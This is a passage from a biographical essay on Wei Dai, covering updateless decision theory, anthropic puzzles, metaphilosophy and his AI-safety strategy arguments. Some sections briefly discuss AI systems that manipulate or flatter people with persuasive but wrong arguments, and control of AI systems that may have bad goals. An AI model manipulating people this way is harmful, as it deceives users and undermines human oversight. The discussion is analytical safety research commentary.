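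In April 2002, Dai asked in *decision theory papers* how many people on the list shared his interest in decision theory for all universes. Two months later he tried to refute the self-sampling assumption, the principle that you should reason as if you were a random member of the set of all observers. In Dai (2002), *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, four copies of a person have to guess the millionth binary digit of pi. Two see the correct digit and two see the wrong one, but none can tell which they have seen. In one version, correct guesses win prizes for the original person. If they all guess the digit they see, the two who are right win a television and a stereo. If they all guess the opposite, the other two win two televisions.

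Say a television is worth 10 to this person and a stereo 8. A random copy who guesses the digit shown has a one-in-four chance of winning each prize, worth 4.5 on average. Guessing the opposite gives a one-in-two chance of a television, worth 5. The self-sampling assumption therefore seems to require the opposite guess, even if the person would rather have one of each than two televisions. Dai withdrew the argument on 27 June, saying he thought he had used the assumption incorrectly. The calculation values each prize separately, and someone who accepts the assumption can avoid the problem by valuing the whole set of prizes instead. In his alternative analysis, which outlasted the criticism, Dai considered himself to be all four copies "simultaneously" and asked what their shared choice would bring about.

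He used a better example in September 2007 (Dai 2007, *against UD+ASSA, part 1*). A mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer and rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. All the copies must then guess whether the die landed on 0, and a correct guess wins financial support for your family. Across the ten possible results there are 100 copies of you, and 91 of them are in the universe where the die landed on 0. By the self-selection assumption, you should be 91% sure that it did. But guessing "no" supports your family in nine universes out of ten, so Dai would guess that.

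Finney suggested that a person could believe the 91% and still guess "no". Dai answered, "we end up ignoring it, so why bother?" Another member, Stathis Papaioannou, noticed that the example depends on the family not being copied. If the scientist instead rewarded each copy that guessed correctly, guessing "yes" would earn rewards for 91 copies and guessing "no" for only nine. Dai's method gives the right answer here too, because the copies' rewards are now the outcomes that matter. The example shows that a person can choose well without the 91%, though it does not prove that the 91% is meaningless.

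The second part of his criticism, which Dai (2019) reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, was about the weights. Different universal computers assign different weights, and there is no basis for choosing one computer as the right one. The theory also leaves out mathematical structures that no computer can generate. Dai warned that an AI built on the theory could never come to believe in such structures, whatever it observed. He concluded that the weights can express how much a person cares about each outcome, so there need not be one true measure. In a decision, doubling a universe's probability has the same effect as caring twice as much about what happens there.

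### From SL4 to LessWrong

From May 2002, Dai also wrote on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer trying to work out how to make such an AI safe, posted there regularly. Timelines Wiki lists threads including "uncertainty in mathematics" (2005) and "prove your source code" (2008), and Dai's decision theory later dealt with both subjects. He also commented on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009 with his posts from that blog, and Dai published his first post there on 7 April, under the name Wei_Dai.

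Yudkowsky had referred to a "timeless decision theory" of his own but had not published it. On 13 August Dai wrote that there seemed little hope of seeing it soon, so he had combined ideas from the forum with some of his own. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) describes the result, which he and others came to call updateless decision theory, or UDT.

Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, a program S. Its input X contains all the AI's memories and sensory data, and it has to choose an output Y. Any program that runs S on X will receive Y. The choice also fixes the result of any equivalent program, such as a copy of S or a predictor's accurate simulation of it. Dai treats a universe as a very large program with S somewhere inside. The agent looks through all the universes it cares about, finds every place where its answer to X makes a difference, and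 chooses the answer with the best overall result. In symbols, it picks the Y that gives the largest value of:

`Sum over E of P_Y(E) × U(E)`

Here E is one way all the universes together might run, P_Y(E) is the probability of E if S returns Y, and U(E) is how much the agent values E. This is a more exact form of the 2001 oracle. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) sums up the idea as "You're all your copies at once", much as Dai had put it in 2002.

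The theory is "updateless" because the agent never uses its observations to rule out universes. After seeing tails, an ordinary Bayesian sets the probability of heads to zero, while Dai's agent still considers both outcomes and chooses the response to tails that is best across all the universes. The two approaches often lead to the same behaviour. In one of Dai's examples, an AI predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white, and a scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. The best plan is to give the proportion of red among the remaining balls, so after one red ball is drawn the AI assigns red a probability of 4/9, as a Bayesian would.

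Dai left two large problems open. One was how to give the agent the "mathematical intuition" it needs to estimate what its choice implies when it can't prove the answer. The other was how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs. He suggested that the theory should by default cover Tegmark's Level 4 multiverse, in which every mathematical structure physically exists. He had founded everything-list to discuss that subject.

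### The counterfactual mugging

UDT differs most clearly from older theories in a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov (2009) introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Omega now tells you that the coin landed tails and asks for the $100. You didn't know about the game beforehand, and you will never play it again.

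Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. UDT pays because the same program S determines both what you do on tails and what Omega predicts on heads. With these sums, paying is the better policy as long as Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time.

Nesov himself raised the obvious objection that once the coin has landed, the $10,000 is out of reach and handing over $100 does you no good. A commenter replied that if you want to be the sort of person who pays when asked, you have to pay when Omega asks. But a critic can agree that being that sort of person is profitable and still deny that paying is rational. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes this argument against a close relative of UDT. In his example, a person sees two boxes. One holds $1,000, and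 a predictor has put $1 million in the other only if it expected the person to leave the $1,000 behind. Schwarz says the rational choice is to take both, although people who irrationally take one usually end up richer.

The case for UDT is stronger when the agent is an AI that can rewrite itself. The two standard theories are causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, and evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for. LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* explains that agents following either theory refuse to pay Omega but would have agreed to the deal in advance. An AI that follows either one therefore has a reason to change its own code before the toss, and its designers might prefer a theory it would not want to replace. This is a good reason to build an AI that pays, but it doesn't show that a person who has already seen tails is making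 a mistake by refusing.

UDT's choices also depend heavily on the agent's starting beliefs. Another commenter invented No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you might meet either of them, paying Omega is the better policy only when the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. An updateless agent has to use the chance it assigned at the start, even after it meets Omega.

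### Corrections and doubts

Dai found a fault in his own theory within months. Suppose Omega copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if the choices differ and nothing if they match. The original UDT has copy 1 ask what its choice implies about copy 2. If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, both get nothing whatever they do. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then A and B look equally good to copy 1, which might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets anything.

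In February 2010 he posted a correction, UDT 1.1. The agent first sets its observation aside and compares plans that state what to do for every possible observation. There are four plans here: both copies choose A, both choose B, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, or the reverse. The last two are equally good, and both copies break the tie in the same way because they run the same program. Each copy then looks at its number and carries out its part of the plan.

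This works for identical agents with the same goals, but agents that differ remained a problem. In January 2011 Dai considered two UDT agents in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One agent has far more computing time, so it may simulate the other, learn its choice and then defect. He sketched UDT2, in which an agent chooses what program to turn itself into and how long to think first. When he reposted the sketch in 2019, he said he was not very happy with it.

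Dai's doubts later extended to the whole approach, and he wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he was "really not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track". UDT ranks whole histories of the world, so it has no place for a person's ordinary wish that things go well for them in particular. It treats rival views about anthropic reasoning as different preferences, and Dai was unsure whether that was right or where the preferences would come from. Humans also can't read their own source code, which makes it hard for them to work out how their choices relate to anyone else's.

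Another of his examples challenges the claim that UDT agents do better. A few causal decision theorists join a large population of UDT agents, and everyone is paired at random for a prisoner's dilemma without knowing which kind of opponent they face. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. If nine opponents in ten follow UDT, the UDT agents do best as a group by cooperating, and they average 2.7 points, while the causal decision theorists defect and average 4.6.

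Dai thought most of these problems were still far from solved. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory by then and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress.

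## What has he argued about AI, and how has he chosen to work?

Dai came to metaphilosophy by asking what people would have to know to build a superhuman AI safely. When he joined LessWrong, Yudkowsky's research group, the Singularity Institute, planned to build one itself. The group became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its members wanted to create a "Friendly AI", a system with goals that are good for humanity, and to prove mathematically that it would keep those goals, before anyone built a system with worse ones.

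Dai agreed that AI was dangerous but doubted the plan. In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011), he suggested it might be better to raise human intelligence first. He later recalled warning Yudkowsky that the plan was very unlikely to succeed and would probably backfire. In his view it did backfire, because it helped inspire the founding of the AI company DeepMind and so contributed to the current race between companies.

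### Security and friendliness

In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (July 2012), Dai considered the case for working on security, his old field, instead of on making AI friendly. Nick Szabo had argued that questions about an AI's goals were hopelessly vague and that people should ask only about computer security. If nobody can break a cipher, the attacker's intelligence and goals don't matter.

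Dai once thought that security work was the best way to improve humanity's chances. He changed his mind, partly because he thought defenders did well in cryptography but badly almost everywhere else. Even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, programs written for security, had serious flaws, and Dai himself had found the weakness in SSH2.

His other reason was that nobody can define "secure" without referring to goals. Suppose you live in an impregnable fortress, and a hostile AI sends you an argument that is wrong but so convincing that you adopt the AI's aims. Everything you own now serves the AI, even though it never breached the walls. To explain what went wrong, you need an account of what your goals were and which ways of changing them are legitimate. The builders of a friendly AI need the same account, so Dai concluded that solving security completely would be about as hard as solving friendliness.

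In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013), Dai explained why he thought a direct attempt to build a "Friendly" AI was beyond people today. An AI that will shape the whole future needs answers to open questions in ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind and most other branches of philosophy. Its builders could solve these problems in advance and program in the answers, but they would have to foresee every problem the AI might meet. They could have the AI consult human minds, or simulations of them, without understanding how those minds do philosophy, but it is hard to test something you don't understand. Or they could work out what philosophical reasoning is and write it as an algorithm. Dai thought this last approach might be the most promising, mainly because so few people had tried it and failed.

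### The argument from philosophical difficulty

He had first raised the subject in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), which asks why humans can do philosophy at all. It is not obvious why evolution would have given foragers the ability to improve on their own theories of probability, and an intelligent machine could easily lack it. An AI programmed to use one fixed rule for assigning prior probabilities would never discover that the rule was wrong. Dai had the same objection to an AI built on his old theory of weighted experiences.

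When a reader asked in his public question thread which philosophical problems people could soon solve, Dai was not sure there were any. He called metaphilosophy "essentially a complete blank" and said that because nobody can say what makes a solution correct, nobody can be very confident of having found one, except where the answer is obvious to almost everyone. In his experience, progress on an interesting problem also tends to reveal complications that make it look harder.

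In February 2019, he gave his full argument in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that a good long-term future seems to depend on getting many hard philosophical questions right. Besides his three approaches from 2013, he listed two that other people had suggested. Humanity could stop developing technology after inventing AI and spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy before settling space. Or people could build AIs that stay under their users' control, and hope that enough users care about philosophy and stay safe until somebody solves the problems. Dai was slightly encouraged by these ideas, but he expected competition and poor coordination to make something go wrong with each.

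*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, published the same month, compares philosophy with mathematics. A proof may take years to find, but checking it settles the debate, whereas in philosophy someone can always produce another counterargument. Dai suggested that philosophy might be a very general but extremely slow way of solving problems. Humans fall back on it when a situation is so unfamiliar that their usual habits give no clear answer, such as when they wonder whether insects deserve moral concern. A machine-learning system in an unfamiliar situation may instead apply what it learned before with full confidence.

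One objection, from a commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), is that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences, and that humans might be making it up from their instincts and surroundings. Dai called this "definitely a possibility" and wished that more people would study it. Another reader replied that this possibility would make work on metaphilosophy more urgent. If there is no right method for an AI to discover, people have to decide which ways of thinking they endorse before they hand philosophy over to AI. This is a good reply, although it makes metaphilosophy closer to a choice than a search for the truth.

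Other readers doubted that metaphilosophy was a good place to start. One wanted to develop a theory of agents first, then use it to model agents who think about philosophy. Another asked whether more people would join Dai if he had more concrete progress to show. The question is fair, because his posts explain why the problem matters much better than they suggest how to solve it. In the 2023 post he wrote that all roads seemed to lead to metaphilosophy, "and yet there's almost nobody here with me".

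### Human safety problems

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (December 2018), Dai argued that even an AI that tries to do what people want could be dangerous, because human values can fail in much the same two ways as machine-learning systems. These systems often behave erratically on data unlike the kind they were trained on, and an attacker can search for inputs that fool them.

The first problem is accidental. A helpful AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral ideas no longer fit their situation. While looking for what its users like most, it might find something like a far more addictive video game. Or it might sincerely try to help them think about ethics and produce an argument that is persuasive but wrong.

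The second problem is deliberate manipulation, where Dai thought the attacker had the advantage. To train an AI to change someone's mind, you only have to check whether the person now believes or does what you wanted. Training one to protect that person is harder because you need to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a reliable test for that. A person could cut off all contact with the outside world, as in the fortress of 2012, but would then have nobody to learn from.

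Dai has continued to press AI developers about such problems. In 2024 Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published a checklist of what a developer would need to do for AI to go well. Dai applauded him for writing it but said it made him more worried. The checklist defined alignment as developers being able to steer their systems confidently, and Dai asked why anyone should expect the developers, or governments that can coerce them, to steer well. They might not be benevolent, he said, and if they were, power or persuasion might corrupt them. He also said the checklist contained almost nothing about how to get the wisdom that the transition to AI would demand.

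### Could AI do the philosophy?

Dai has doubted for years that capable AI will help with philosophy as it helps with everything else, which would be the obvious answer to his argument. AI training needs large amounts of data or feedback that is quick and easy to get, and philosophy offers little of either. In January 2024 he compared the problem to image generators, which could produce beautiful pictures but often drew hands with six fingers. By spring 2025 Dai acknowledged that they had become much better at drawing hands, though leading models still miscounted the fingers in an existing picture. When shown eight fingers, three models answered ten and one answered twelve. The improvement in drawing weakens his analogy by showing that a lagging skill can catch up, although a bad philosophical argument is harder to spot than a sixth finger.

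He also fears that AI could slow philosophy down. A model that is better at making arguments sound plausible than at getting them right may convince people of false conclusions or flatter them into keeping mistaken beliefs. For the same reason, he is sceptical of AI control, the effort to get useful work safely out of systems that may have bad goals. Dai expected controlled AIs to help with the easily verified parts of alignment and leave the confusing parts unsolved. Meanwhile, better control would make AI more profitable and so speed up the race.

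Several writers are more hopeful. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, accepts that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified but thinks AI could become good at philosophy. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, expects AI systems to drive a significant part of philosophical research, and expects that research to need far more capital than it does now. He also mentions that journals already receive many AI-generated papers of dubious quality, which is closer to what Dai fears.

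In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) describes Pensatura, a working prototype he is developing with Caleb Ontiveros that builds a permanent record of arguments. Each entry states its premises and how they are supposed to support the conclusion, and later entries can challenge either. Pensatura uses Lean, a proof-checking program, to check arguments it has put into formal language. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true, and philosophers often disagree about the premises.

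Dai had described a related difficulty in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good they can. Arguments and counterarguments form a tree that grows exponentially. If every argument gets three replies, the tenth round alone contains 59,049 replies. Nobody knows how much of the tree people need to explore to settle a question, and philosophers who have read the same part often reach different conclusions. AI could extend the tree quickly, but it might follow the wrong branches or produce more than any human could read. People would then be tempted to let it draw the conclusions too.

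Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who writes about AI risk, takes a position between these views in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He agrees that AIs will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them, and that how they handle those questions matters. But he rejects the idea that people must build AIs they would trust as dictators of the universe. His view lowers the standard AIs have to meet, though somebody still has to judge whether they have met it. A later Forethought podcast discussed whether people could recognize an AI that was superhuman at philosophy.

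Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, questioned in 2025 whether more philosophy was desirable. He argued that intellectuals have often been the keenest believers in destructive ideologies, and that rules of thumb such as protecting free speech and democracy may be safer than elaborate reasoning. Dai replied that he was defending careful, sceptical philosophy, and that its strongest conclusion so far is how little anyone knows about what is valuable. He therefore wants humanity to keep its options open. Ngo worried that this reply relied too heavily on the word "careful", since Dai himself thought that even LessWrong's leading figure had not been careful enough.

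### Illegible problems

In November 2025 Dai explained why some safety research might do harm. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI until someone appears to have solved it. Illegible problems are obscure or fall into a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy an AI without a solution.

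Suppose a company won't release a system until it has solved a legible problem, which will take five years. A separate illegible problem will take eight. If extra researchers solve the legible problem in three years, the company releases the system two years sooner, leaving less time for the illegible one. But if someone persuades the company's leaders that the illegible problem is real, they have a reason to wait until both are solved. Dai concluded that making a problem legible can be almost as valuable as solving it, and that work on highly legible problems may have negative value.

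Some readers doubted that leaders would wait for legible problems to be solved before releasing a system. One expected competition to push a company into a release even if the company knew of a 20% chance of catastrophe. If that is right, solving the legible problem makes the system safer without bringing its release forward, so the argument against such work fails. Making other problems legible would also achieve less. Another comment on *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* suggested that the most important illegible problem might be that leaders don't realize they should look beyond the legible ones.

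Days later, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai listed the problems he had tried to bring to people's attention over the years, including the concentration of power after advanced AI, the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking precautions, and the human tendency to overlook risks while trying to do good. Seeing them together left him with "some hopelessness" about whether the right people would ever understand them all. He hoped future AI advisers might understand them all, but they would need to be good at philosophy.

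### Strategy and a pause

Dai supports a pause in AI development now. In exchanges on the Effective Altruism Forum, he faced the objection that a pause would do far more good later, perhaps ten times as much, once AI could help solve the remaining problems. He asked why there could be only one pause. He argued that an early pause could set a precedent and create the mechanisms for another, and that people could use the time to make AI better at philosophy. If they wait, the AI available during the later pause may be excellent at mathematics, engineering and persuasion but poor at the subjects they most need help with. He granted that the best timing is unclear if the world is willing to have only one short pause.

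He has also come to think that humans are terrible at strategy, by which he means the largest decisions about where to go, not the execution of particular plans. Asked what he would do if a pause proved impossible, he said that AI with good strategic judgment might then matter even more than AI that is good at philosophy, because people could ask it what they should be asking. He also noted, against his usual view, that AI could conceivably speed up philosophy and strategy more than science, since science often has to wait for experiments and the other two mostly don't.

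In June 2026 Dai discussed many of these questions with Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, including whether AI's wisdom must lag behind its technical skill and how worrying AI "superpersuasion" is. They also discussed whether a good future requires agreement about philosophy or only well-designed institutions. In a written reply to a similar proposal, Dai had said that an obvious obstacle to institutions meant to let the better arguments win is that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thought overcoming this would take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy convincing enough for everyone to accept.

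### Forums in place of papers

Dai has developed nearly all these ideas in posts and comments. In *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019), he admitted he was somewhat embarrassed when people asked what he did as an independent researcher, because he mostly commented on other people's posts and occasionally had an idea of his own. But he had noticed that his best ideas came from commenting, so he recommended it to others. It felt more like play than work, showed him gaps in his knowledge, and gave him a reason to fill them. He acknowledged that he might be unusual in finding it so easy.

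Dai used this method best in his long exchanges with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, where he turned a general complaint about philosophy into an objection to one step of a particular design. Christiano proposed that a person could answer a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones for AI assistants, which would split them further. Developers would then train a new AI to imitate the whole arrangement and repeat the process. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai compared this to translation. A skilled translator knows much that comes to mind only when reading a whole sentence, and that knowledge is lost if each helper sees a single word. People's sense of how to be helpful while leaving someone else in control might work the same way. If so, an AI built from tiny subtasks could lose the quality that was supposed to make it safe.

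Working in writing has drawbacks. Dai likes text because it puts him under less pressure to respond quickly, but he said he had come to avoid live conversation too much and invited readers to call him for practice. Ngo thought Dai would have more influence if he were better at bringing his ideas to other people.

Dai has also stayed outside organizations. A LessWrong user mentioned that Dai had declined to become a research associate at MIRI and had apparently never joined any similar group. His objections to MIRI's plan are one likely reason. When another organization tried to recruit him, he listed the pros and cons, noting that he had an independent income and would have to work remotely.

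In August 2025 he disclosed that he had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic's first funding round. He did not want to signal approval of the company's plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also feared that owning a stake would bias what he thought and said about the company. Jaan Tallinn, who did invest, interpreted the decision as an application of functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT. On that reading, Dai was choosing a policy for everyone in a similar position. Dai replied that this was not his reasoning, because he was too unsure how to apply such theories in practice and suspected that human decisions are too loosely connected for the theories to make much difference. He relied mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics for his own choices.

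Tallinn argued that Anthropic would have found the money anyway, and that he could spend his profits on AI safety. When a reader estimated that Dai had missed a return of 350 times the investment, Dai said he had no regrets, partly because he found it hard to identify people who would do more good than harm with the money. He gave the example of MIRI, which had been trying to build AI when he thought it should be campaigning for a pause. Now that it was campaigning, he thought it was too confident that AI would turn out misaligned and paid too little attention to other risks.
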